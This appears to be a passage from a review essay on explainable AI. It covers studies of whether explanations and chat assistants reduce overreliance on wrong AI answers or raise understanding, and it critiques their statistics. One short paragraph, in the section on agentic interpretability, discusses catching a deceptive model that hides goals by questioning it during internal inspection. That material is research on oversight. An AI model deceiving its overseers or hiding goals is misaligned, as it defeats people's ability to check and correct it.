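Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people accepted those answers less often. For example, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, 83% of those with consistent explanations, and about 73% of those with no explanation. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, something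 else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

Readers may also need a reminder to look for contradictions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of 604 people, found that a short video presenting language models as machines made people less likely to rely on contradictory answers.

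More recent evidence also suggests that explanations do little to help people reject bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that combines several kinds of input. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a significant difference.

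### Problems that people can't solve themselves

People could check Theta's answers by opening a source or comparing two numbers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems chosen to be hard for participants to check. High-school graduates judged answers by the language model DeepSeek R1 to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

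There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of the answers people judged correct that were actually wrong:

false trust = (wrong answers judged correct) ÷ (all answers judged correct)

Since half of the answers were wrong, someone who guessed would have a false trust of about 50%.

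| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces increased acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without increasing acceptance of wrong ones. Only one-sided arguments made people accept more wrong answers, and they increased acceptance of right answers by much more. False trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, which the researchers attribute to participants' limited knowledge. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and increase false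 trust.

The differences between the groups are also uncertain, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Even if we treat all the judgements as independent, a difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points. The group shown arguments for and against an answer did best, but this could be chance. Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar by highlighting evidence for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with the low-confidence advice, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

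Participants said in 83% of cases that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the reasoning trace. But another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote that argument after R1 had given the answer. It may have been a good argument for the answer, but it was not a record of how R1 had reached it.

People also judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful: 56% of their judgements were right, compared with 67% when they did not find it helpful. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not. Confusing traces may have made people suspicious, and R1's traces may have been more confusing when its answer was wrong.

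### Evidence next to the answer

Evidence might help more if people could read it without leaving the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowd workers eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and got half of them right. Two documents it had used as evidence were in the same window, and participants could open them with a click.

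One group saw an explanation of the model's verdict, a second saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
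| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used right or wrong verdicts. But people in every group used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. This is far more checking than Kim and colleagues saw with links to websites.

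Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people judge an AI's output. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every group had the evidence. People may also have accepted few wrong verdicts partly because they could choose to "do more research", which let them express doubt without saying that the model was wrong.

People who were given explanations opened fewer documents but did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. They may have used the explanations to find the relevant passage faster. One participant wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". Others judged the evidence by its appearance. The documents did not name their sources, and some people put more trust in documents that contained statistics, which would not protect them against false numbers.

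Even detailed evidence may not help if using it takes too much work. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited text that a language model had written about scientific papers. One interface gave ordinary citations, while the other broke the text into claims and showed which ones the papers supported. Participants trusted the model less after using the detailed interface, but they did not edit its text significantly more. Some found the additional information cluttered, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people kept the model's text to avoid a demanding task. The result fits the cost-benefit account, since checking was still hard work even though trust had fallen.

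### When explanations helped people catch errors

One experiment clearly goes against the general pattern. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions each, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four. The students were split into four groups of 20, all of which saw the model's answers. One group also saw the model's explanations, another saw an expert's explanations, and a third saw the probability the model gave to each option.

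The researchers measured how often people agreed with the model's right answers and how often they recovered from its wrong ones. To recover, a person had to reject the model's answer and choose the correct one, which is harder than only rejecting it.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
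| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People given the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the model's own score of 60%, so they can't have just been copying its answers. They also gave the explanations the highest ratings for understanding and clarity, and here the ratings matched people's performance.

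The improvement in overall accuracy is large and statistically clear. The improvement in recovery is less certain because it rests on 38 corrected errors out of 80, compared with 22 out of 80 for people who saw only the answers. If we treat these outcomes as independent, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy. That would be a surprising coincidence, so one of them may be a mistake. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

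The same researchers found no such benefit for Raven's matrices, visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. They tested 100 students in five groups, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students without AI answered 25% of the puzzles correctly, and those with it answered between 54% and 61%, but nothing added to the AI's answer made a significant difference. People given explanations from a language model agreed with 84.2% of right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of wrong ones, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. A test across all four groups that had the AI's answers found no significant difference in recovery (*p* = 0.055), so the gap is at most weak evidence that probabilities helped people catch errors better than explanations did.

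A smaller experiment with 27 students separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Students solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either text or a map of the parts of the image that had most affected the AI's answer. They could change their own answer each time.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
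|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. When the AI was wrong, people were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation.

### Whether the reader can check the answer

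The explanations that reduced overreliance generally gave people a way to check the answer. In the large mazes, they could see the path cross a wall, and in the question about Brazil, they could compare the two populations. An LSAT question contains all the relevant facts, so a reader can check whether an argument supports the chosen option.

Explanations helped less when checking was too difficult or when they saved no effort. Highlighting words in a beer review, for example, saves readers little work. Readers have to translate a written description of a visual puzzle back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues give this as one possible reason why their explanations helped with the LSAT but not with the puzzles. They note that the two experiments also used different models and explanations, so they can't isolate the cause.

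The type of task can't be the whole explanation, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found no benefit. Their explanations were at most two sentences long and included a supporting argument for every wrong option. Cohen and colleagues reused these expert explanations and found that they helped less than the language model's. Perhaps flawed reasoning is easier to spot in a model's own argument for its wrong answer than in a short defence by someone who knows the answer is wrong. The participants also differed, since Cohen and colleagues tested science and engineering students, who may be better at following a long argument than the crowd workers in the earlier study.

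Only the maze experiments deliberately varied how easy an explanation was to check. Ease of checking best accounts for the other studies' results, but this is an interpretation. It may matter less with newer models if their explanations for wrong answers contain fewer visible contradictions. A conversation could make checking easier by letting people ask for a missing step or source, if they see a reason to ask.

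### Catching errors without understanding the model

People can stop accepting wrong answers without learning anything about the model. Someone who sees a path cross a wall knows that this answer is wrong, but can't tell which maze the AI will get wrong next. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the errors evenly across mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that people would not notice a pattern.

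Overreliance also falls if people become suspicious of every answer, so researchers need to measure how often people accept right answers as well as wrong ones.

An explanation also doesn't have to be faithful to help people check an answer. The experts who wrote the LSAT explanations were arguing for an answer, not reporting a model's reasoning. Sun, whose thesis includes the fact-checking experiment as a chapter, treats usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities. Reduced overreliance is evidence that an explanation is useful, not that it is faithful.

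Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and many of them thought its explanations were at least partly accurate accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed. A person might therefore use an explanation sensibly to check an answer and still misunderstand how the model works.

High overreliance doesn't prove that people misunderstand a model. The researchers who used PaperTrail became more wary of the language model but still kept most of its text. Someone who knows where a model tends to fail may still accept its answer when checking would take too long.

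## Does asking questions teach more than reading an explanation?

Someone who writes an explanation has to guess what readers don't know. In a conversation, people can say what confuses them, and the explainer can respond to that.

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) say in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* that they often could not have anticipated what people would ask about an explanation. They let 60 university students and staff question an expert about explanations of image classifiers, models that name what a picture shows. Some of the explanations were heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affected the model's answer. Several participants took the name literally and thought the model recognised animals by their warmth. One asked how this could work with photographs, "since the animal isn't generating heat". Others confused the program that produced the explanation with the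 model it explained.

Of the 397 questions participants asked, 180 were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is or what an explanation method is for, and only 16 were about how to read the pictures. A written explanation could include many of the answers if its author knew that people needed them.

Choosing a question may also help people learn, because they first have to work out what they want to know. But they can only ask about gaps they notice, and the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed often filled such gaps with assumptions instead of asking.

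### Agentic interpretability

If people don't know what to ask, the model could take the initiative. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind position paper (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), proposes that an LLM should teach people about itself over several turns. The LLM would build a mental model of the person and use it to help them build a better mental model of the LLM. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" interpretability, in which researchers study a model's internal workings.

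Their definition requires a model to answer questions, offer explanations that nobody requested, suggest what to explore next, and keep track of what the person knows and misunderstands. An ordinary chatbot that only answers questions does not meet it. They argue that a model that doesn't track the person's understanding can only guess what to explain, and would succeed by luck or by writing at great length. A model that tracked the loan officer's understanding could have warned the officer that a short credit history matters less when an applicant's debts are low.

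Their analogy is a good teacher, who judges a lesson by what the student understands. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with guidance. In one of the paper's examples, all of which are hypothetical, a chess program finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then sets puzzles at that level to teach a strategy no human has used. The player can ask questions along the way.

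The proposal depends on a cooperative model, and Kim, Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be the wrong tool for a model that successfully deceives people. Conversation is also an inefficient way to examine a model completely, so it may miss important behaviour. They therefore consider inspective methods better suited to high-stakes safety work, such as checking a model for hidden goals.

One proposed use of questioning is to catch deceptive models. Researchers could question a model while altering its internal parts, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see happening inside it. This might well expose a lie, but the evidence would come largely from the inspection.

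An honest model can also mislead people, because it may be unable to explain its own behaviour correctly. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues compare it to a native speaker who talks fluently but can't state the rules of grammar. They suggest that the person and the model can work out the reasons for its behaviour together, with the person proposing new cases and the model showing what it would do. This way, people learn from the model's behaviour and don't have to rely on its account of itself.

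*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) also objects that what a person learns depends on the path the conversation takes, which makes the result hard to reproduce or compare with anyone else's. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that the model could write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, so that people have something to share and criticise. But if the model described itself wrongly in the conversation, its summary would probably repeat the mistake.

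It is also uncertain how well language models can track what a person understands. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* had 300 people spend up to 15 minutes learning about a board game, black holes or the sleep cycle from Llama 3.1, and analysed 277 of them. In some conversations, the researchers instructed the model to monitor the learner's understanding and adapt to it. With these instructions, the model asked more questions to check what people knew, and people sent it more messages, an average of 9.3 compared with 8.2. But it monitored and adapted inconsistently, and it tended to lecture with or without the instructions. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

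The experiments that compare conversation with other formats test something simpler, in which the person asks and the explainer answers.

### Looking up facts about a model

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that translates a typed question into a small programming language, runs the matching analysis on the model and puts the result into a prepared sentence. The researchers asked 45 health workers questions about a model that predicts diabetes, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Each person used TalkToModel for five questions and a dashboard of charts for another five.

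With TalkToModel, the health workers answered 86% of the questions and got 91.8% of those answers right. With the dashboard, they answered 75% and got 66.1% right. Of all the questions, including those they gave up on, they got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. They were also about twice as fast with TalkToModel.

This is a large advantage, but people had the tool in front of them while they answered. The test shows that they could look up facts about the model more easily, but it gives little evidence of whether they could predict its outputs afterwards. Almost half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions, which required them to find the right tab, select a patient and rank the features. A better menu might have prevented many of these mistakes.

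*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced TalkToModel's language components with a small language model and left the analyses unchanged. Thirty people answered 92.1% of questions correctly with the new version, compared with 59.0% with the original. Some questions needed several turns, and the original sometimes failed to identify what a word like "it" referred to. This shows how much the quality of the conversation can matter, but the study compared two chat systems, not a chat with a written explanation, and people again had the systems open while answering.

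### Talking with an expert

Zhang and colleagues tested people after the conversation had ended. They recruited 120 people and gave each one explanations from either Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps, or LIME, which outlines the regions of a picture that counted most towards the answer. Half of the participants then discussed an example in a text chat with what they believed was an AI system, but a human expert wrote the replies. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, reading the same page without a chat.

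Everyone took a test with five pictures before and after. For each picture, three classifiers gave the same answer but had different explanations, and participants had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures. The classifiers' accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. Guessing would be correct a third of the time.

| | Correct before | Correct after | Rated understanding before (1–7) | Rated understanding after (1–7) |
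|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LIME** | | | | |
| Conversation | 38% | 53% | 4.03 | 5.30 |
| Reading | 37% | 40% | 4.57 | 4.60 |
| **Grad-CAM** | | | | |
| Conversation | 82% | 92% | 4.17 | 5.43 |
| Reading | 81% | 79% | 4.07 | 4.40 |

After a conversation, people chose correctly more often and rated their understanding higher, so on this test the conversation did not produce an illusion of understanding. But the gain was modest, less than one extra correct choice out of five.

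The readers were also at a disadvantage because they reread a page they had already found confusing, while the other group received answers from an expert over an average of 27 turns. The experiment therefore shows that an expert's help is better than rereading, but not whether people would have learned as much by reading the expert's answers.

The test also measures whether people understand the explanations rather than the model. Zhang and colleagues chose pictures for which the more accurate classifier had the more sensible explanation. In one example, the best classifier relied on the head and body of a Siamese cat, while another relied partly on the background. Participants could do well by learning to prefer explanations that highlight several parts of the animal, but this preference might not lead them to the more accurate classifier on pictures the researchers had not selected. Participants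 never had to predict how a classifier would label a new picture.

### Replacing the expert with a chatbot

The follow-up experiment, *Conversational Explanations*, used the same test but replaced the expert with a language model that can also process images. The researchers started from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, and had it write thousands of practice conversations about explanations. A second program removed replies it judged false, and the researchers trained the model on the rest. They repeated this several times and called the resulting chatbot EMCEE.

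They then divided 60 people equally between EMCEE, the original LLaVA-1.5 and 15 minutes of reading, this time with four kinds of explanation. The table shows how often people chose the most accurate classifier before and after the conversation or reading.

| Explanation | Reading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36% → 32% | 36% → 44% | 36% → 52% |
| Grad-CAM | 80% → 84% | 76% → 84% | 80% → 92% |
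| Integrated Gradients | 20% → 24% | 24% → 28% | 20% → 44% |
| SHAP | 44% → 48% | 48% → 60% | 48% → 80% |
| **Average** | **45% → 47%** | **46% → 54%** | **46% → 67%** |

Only five people saw each combination of explanation and format, so the result in each row is very uncertain. The rise from 48% to 80% for SHAP, for example, is eight more correct choices out of 25. The overall difference between the groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.007), and EMCEE's users improved most with every kind of explanation. They seem to have learned about as much as people who talked with the human expert, at least for LIME and Grad-CAM, the two methods tested in both experiments.

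Three annotators checked 30 answers from each chatbot and judged about 83% of EMCEE's and 72% of LLaVA-1.5's to be factually correct. People rated their understanding 0.8 points higher on the seven-point scale after talking with LLaVA-1.5, and 1.3 points higher after talking with EMCEE. LLaVA-1.5 therefore raised perceived understanding by more than half as much as EMCEE did, but raised test scores by less than half as much. With 20 people in each group this could be chance, though it is what we would expect if a fluent but less accurate conversation raised confidence more easily than knowledge.

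### The same answers, read or requested

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison. Both groups had access to the same explanations and were tested on how well they could anticipate the outputs of a random forest that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The experiment had three phases. In the first, which measured intuition, participants saw descriptions of people and made predictions without having seen the model's outputs or any explanation.

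In the learning phase, participants predicted the model's output for variants of the same people, then saw the real output and the explanations. The static group got all the explanations at once in a written report. The interactive group saw a panel of questions, and clicking on one added it and its answer to a chat window. After each case, participants predicted the output for another slightly altered version of the person, with the changes highlighted.

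In the final phase, participants returned to the people from the first phase and predicted the model's output for each one without help. The researchers scored these predictions using item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for some cases being harder than others.

Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed 107 of them, 54 in a static group that read explanations and 53 in an interactive group that asked questions. The groups did not differ significantly in intuition (*p* = 0.27), but the interactive group predicted the model better at the end (*p* = 0.004). Based on the reported test statistic, a randomly chosen person from the interactive group would outscore one from the static group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. This is a noticeable difference, but the two groups' scores still overlapped considerably.

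Among readers, those who did well at the start also tended to do well at the end (a correlation of 0.43), while the interactive group showed no significant correlation. Mindlin and colleagues report that readers often did not change their predictions after the learning phase. These readers may have kept relying on common sense about who earns a high income rather than on knowledge of the model.

The interactive group understood more than the static group, but it did not rate its understanding significantly higher or feel more confident in its final predictions. This is the reverse of an illusion of understanding. The groups may have been similarly confident simply because the researchers told participants after the learning phase how many of their predictions had been right, and both groups had done about equally well up to then.

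That equal performance is also a reason for caution, because the interactive group did significantly better on only one of the two sets of predictions that participants made after seeing explanations. Perhaps both formats were good enough for predicting the effect of a small change to a case people had just studied, and asking questions mainly helped them remember what they had learned, though the experiment was not designed to test this.

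### Which questions went with learning

The panel offered seven questions. Participants could ask which attributes had the biggest or smallest impact on a prediction, how strong each attribute was, what would have to change to reverse the prediction, and how much could change without reversing it. They could also pick one attribute and ask what would happen if only its value changed, or how its values were distributed in the data.

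Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 participants in the interactive group who had improved most with 15 who had not improved at all. Those who improved asked more questions, especially about what would happen if a single attribute changed. They typically began with the most important attributes and then explored individual ones. The others more often started with a single attribute and stopped sooner.

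The more successful order makes sense, because someone who knows which attributes matter can choose a useful one to change. But both groups rated questions about changing a single attribute as the least useful, so their ratings would have been a poor guide to which questions to offer.

Teaching people this order might not help them. Participants chose their own questions, and someone who is interested in the task will probably ask more and also try harder on the test. People who started with low scores also had more room to improve. Researchers could test whether the order helps by assigning it at random. Mindlin and colleagues ask whether a system should guide people from general to specific questions or let them choose.

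### What the result leaves open

Participants in the interactive group chose questions from a panel of seven instead of writing their own. This helped the comparison because the system could not misunderstand them, but it also removed one of the main problems with dialogue, which is that people may not know what they can ask. In free conversation, some people would ask better questions than those seven, and others would stop after one follow-up, as the loan officer did.

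The exclusions are harder to dismiss. The researchers removed 93 of the 200 people, for reasons such as rushing, failing attention checks or not finishing. They also excluded as inattentive anyone who justified a final prediction by "Work Life Balance", a meaningless attribute they had added to each description and that the explanations always presented as the least important. This criterion was closely connected with what the experiment measured, because someone could have paid attention and still misunderstood the model. If one format caused more of these misunderstandings than the other, excluding these people would distort the comparison. The remaining groups were almost equal in size, which is reassuring, although each format may have lost different kinds of people.

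Time is another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues matched reading time to the average length of a conversation, but Mindlin and colleagues did not describe a similar control. People who clicked through questions may have spent longer than those who got a full report and could skim it. Mindlin and colleagues cite earlier research in which interaction improved understanding but took more time. If time was the cause, making readers slow down might work as well as letting them ask questions.

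The result also comes from a small classifier with a fixed list of attributes, and separate programs calculated the explanations. A language model that explains itself can receive any input, and its explanations may be unfaithful. Even for the classifier, the result shows little about how participants would predict unfamiliar cases, because they had just studied variants of the people used in the final test.

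Mindlin and colleagues also did not separately score the cases that the model got wrong, so the interactive group's whole advantage could have come from cases that the model got right.

### Chat compared with a list of common questions

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* did measure errors separately. Its 42 participants worked with a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The researchers had trained it on too little data so that it would make visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. All participants saw the same charts of how each feature affected the predictions and practised on 16 cases with feedback. One group could also question an assistant based on a language model, while the other could read written answers to common questions, which the researchers had collected in a pretest.

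Afterwards, without any help, participants answered questions about how the model behaves and where it errs.

| | Chat | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's behaviour | 50% | 47% |
| Questions about where it errs | 34% | 31% |
| Average error of people's own forecasts (bicycles) | 101 | 98 |

None of these differences was significant. The researchers don't expect a much larger sample to change this, but their margin of error for the questions about errors is about 10 percentage points, so the chat could have raised those scores by over 10 points or lowered them by several.

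The written help here was probably better than in the other experiments, because its writers knew what people tended to ask. Both groups also made predictions and saw how far off they were, which may teach people much of what they would otherwise learn by asking questions. Participants made only modest use of the help, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who question a model at length.

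## When does conversation raise confidence without understanding, and can it correct errors?

People in the bicycle experiment used the chat too little for it to have had much effect. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people questioned an assistant at length. One group sent a language model 1,946 messages, about three per decision. This group followed the AI's advice more often than people who got no explanations, including when the advice was wrong, and their decisions were no better.

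### A chat assistant for loan decisions

Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applications. For each one, they saw 11 facts about the applicant, decided whether the applicant was creditworthy, rated their confidence and named the three facts that had influenced them most. They then saw the model's decision and could change their own. The researchers chose the applications so that the model was right on seven and wrong on three. In a pilot study, 20 people without the model's advice were right about 60% of the time.

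One group saw only the model's decision. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as how much each fact had counted and what the model would decide if the details changed. The other three groups each got the same explanations from a different chat assistant. The first assistant followed a script and offered buttons and menus. The second followed a similar script but also compared the explanations with the reasons the participant had given. The third ran on GPT-4 and let participants type freely.

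| | Decision only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Scripted chat with comparison | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Relative positive AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Relative positive self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

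Self-reliance, or how often people kept a right answer when the model was wrong, fell by about half with the dashboard and by four-fifths with the language-model chat. It was significantly lower in every group with explanations than in the group without them, and lower with the language-model chat than with the dashboard. AI reliance, or how often people switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one, rose in all four groups. Only the scripted chat's increase stood out statistically, but it missed the stricter threshold the researchers had set for testing several hypotheses.

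The gains and losses largely cancelled out, so accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.059). All five groups did worse than the 70% they would have scored by copying the model every time.

There were only two possible decisions, so we can calculate from accuracy and agreement how often people accepted right and wrong advice. People who saw only the decision agreed with about 76% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. These figures rose to 90% and 87% with the scripted chat, and to 87% and 93% with the language-model chat. The three wrong answers may have been tempting, since the model was highly confident in two of them. Even so, the conversations did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

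People with a chat assistant spent 11 to 28 minutes longer than people with the dashboard, but the extra time did not lead to better decisions either. In the experiment by Mindlin and colleagues, by contrast, extra time was one possible reason why people who asked questions learned more than readers.

### Was it an illusion of understanding?

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth and think the language model strengthened it. The experiment did not test this, because no participant had to explain how the model worked and then rate their understanding again.

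People's ratings of their own understanding are also weak evidence. They did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats, but each rating came from a single question, such as whether the explanations had improved people's understanding of the influential features. The main analysis left out the group without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations of any kind raised perceived understanding.

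The paper's abstract also says that conversation can increase trust, but the support for this is weak. People with the dashboard or a scripted chat rated the model as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its decisions did, but these two groups did not differ significantly.

The strongest hint of an illusion comes from differences between individuals. People who said the explanations had helped them understand the features agreed with the model more often (a correlation of 0.25) and kept fewer of their right answers when the model was wrong (−0.29), but were no more accurate (0.05). We would expect this pattern if feeling that they understood led people to follow bad advice. But people who generally trust automated systems also gave higher ratings and kept fewer right answers, so this general trust could explain both the ratings and the lost answers.

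People who scored well on the objective measure, which compared their own reasons with the model's, were more accurate overall. But they too switched away from more right answers when the model was wrong, apparently because adopting a model's reasons makes people more likely to adopt its mistakes.

The language-model group scored lowest on this measure, although it looked up feature importance more often than the groups with scripted chats. Its members may have accepted the scoring model's decisions without accepting its reasons. Some asked the assistant for its own opinion, for example "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" If the assistant agreed with the scoring model, they could have taken its answer as a second opinion, even though the assistant was relying on that same model.

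He and colleagues added the language-model chat as a follow-up after preregistering their hypotheses and methods for the study. They recruited its 61 participants separately instead of randomly assigning them, so this group may have differed from the others at the outset. The chat also used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The group's low self-reliance is a warning about fluent assistants, but the result needs a preregistered replication with a current model.

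People generally became more confident after seeing the model's advice, but average confidence did not differ significantly between the groups. In the language-model group, final confidence rose over the first few decisions and then fell. He et al. interpret this pattern in one place as people correcting their overconfidence, and in another as a sign that the assistant had strengthened the illusion of understanding.

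### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

People can also go wrong by using an accurate explanation for a question it can't answer. Xuan and colleagues examined this in their nine interviews by showing people three explanations of why a fictional applicant, Alex, had received a credit score of 31 when he needed 50. For each explanation, people had to say which features had mattered most, whether a feature had helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if it increased, and what he could change to reach 50. None of the explanations could answer all four questions.

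One explanation was a set of what-if curves, each showing how Alex's score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. All nine people used the curves to judge which features had mattered most. One reasoned that Alex's record of paying on time must have mattered most because its curve was the steepest. But feature importance here measures how far Alex's actual values moved his score from an average applicant's. If his payment record was about average, it would have made little difference to his score, even if its curve was steep.

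People drew similar conclusions from the other explanations. Seven assumed that the features in the smallest successful change mattered most. Four used the feature-importance chart to work out how a feature should change, and one of them reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values that needed to rise. But a high value can also count against an applicant. For example, someone who has used most of their available credit is unlikely to improve their score by using more.

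People often kept making these mistakes after seeing more explanations. One dashboard user ranked the features from the what-if curves, saw that the feature-importance chart seemed to match, and took this as confirmation that the curves could show importance. The chat assistant answered people's questions with a suitable explanation but never told them why the one they had been using was unsuitable. Another participant still preferred to rank features from the curves after reading about feature importance.

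A larger experiment suggests that such mistakes are common. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of models that predict disease. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it could settle and one that it couldn't. "Cannot infer from the explanation" was therefore the right answer for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than twice on average.

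A feature-importance chart was easier to read than a counterfactual explanation, but people were significantly more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from the chart. They correctly judged what the chart showed 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the counterfactual explanation. Those who drew unsupported conclusions were also more confident than those who recognised that the chart did not provide the answer.

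### A chatbot that states the limits of an explanation

Xuan and colleagues designed a chat assistant to correct these misunderstandings. They based it on research into refutation texts, which correct a false belief by stating it, explaining why it is wrong and offering an alternative. Their assistant, the Explanation Navigator, runs on GPT-5.1 and handles each question in four steps:

1. It works out what the person wants to know about the model.
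2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that question, using notes on what each kind of explanation is for, how a program produces it and what it can't show.
3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the assistant tells the person why.
4. It then shows an explanation that can answer the question and says why this one is suitable.

Suppose the loan officer is looking at a what-if curve and asks which feature mattered most. The assistant would reply that the curve shows the effect of changing one feature at a time, so it can't be used to rank features, and would then show a feature-importance chart.

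The researchers tested the assistant with 316 people. Half saw feature-importance charts and half saw what-if curves. Within each half, one group had no chat, another had a version of the assistant that only stated limits (steps 1 to 3), and a third had the full Navigator. Everyone studied explanations for two example applicants. People with an assistant had to ask it at least five questions about each applicant.

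Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants. They could see the explanations for these applicants but could no longer use the assistant. The explanations contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the right answer was "Cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | No chat | Limits only | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature-importance chart** | | | |
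| Questions it could answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Questions it couldn't answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| All ten, as reported | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| **What-if curves** | | | |
| Questions they could answer (calculated) | 76% | 72% | 89% |
| Questions they couldn't answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| All ten, as reported | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

The full Navigator raised overall scores by about 27 points for feature-importance charts and about 32 for what-if curves. Some of the reported figures for the feature-importance charts are inconsistent. Calculating the totals from the scores for each kind of question, with four questions of one kind and six of the other, gives 44.3% without a chat and 71.6% with the Navigator, so the improvement is about 27 points either way.

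Stating an explanation's limits helped people recognise what it couldn't show, and adding a suitable explanation helped considerably more. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the two explanations makes the original's limits clearer. Even with the full Navigator, people still drew unsupported conclusions on more than a third of the questions the explanation couldn't answer.

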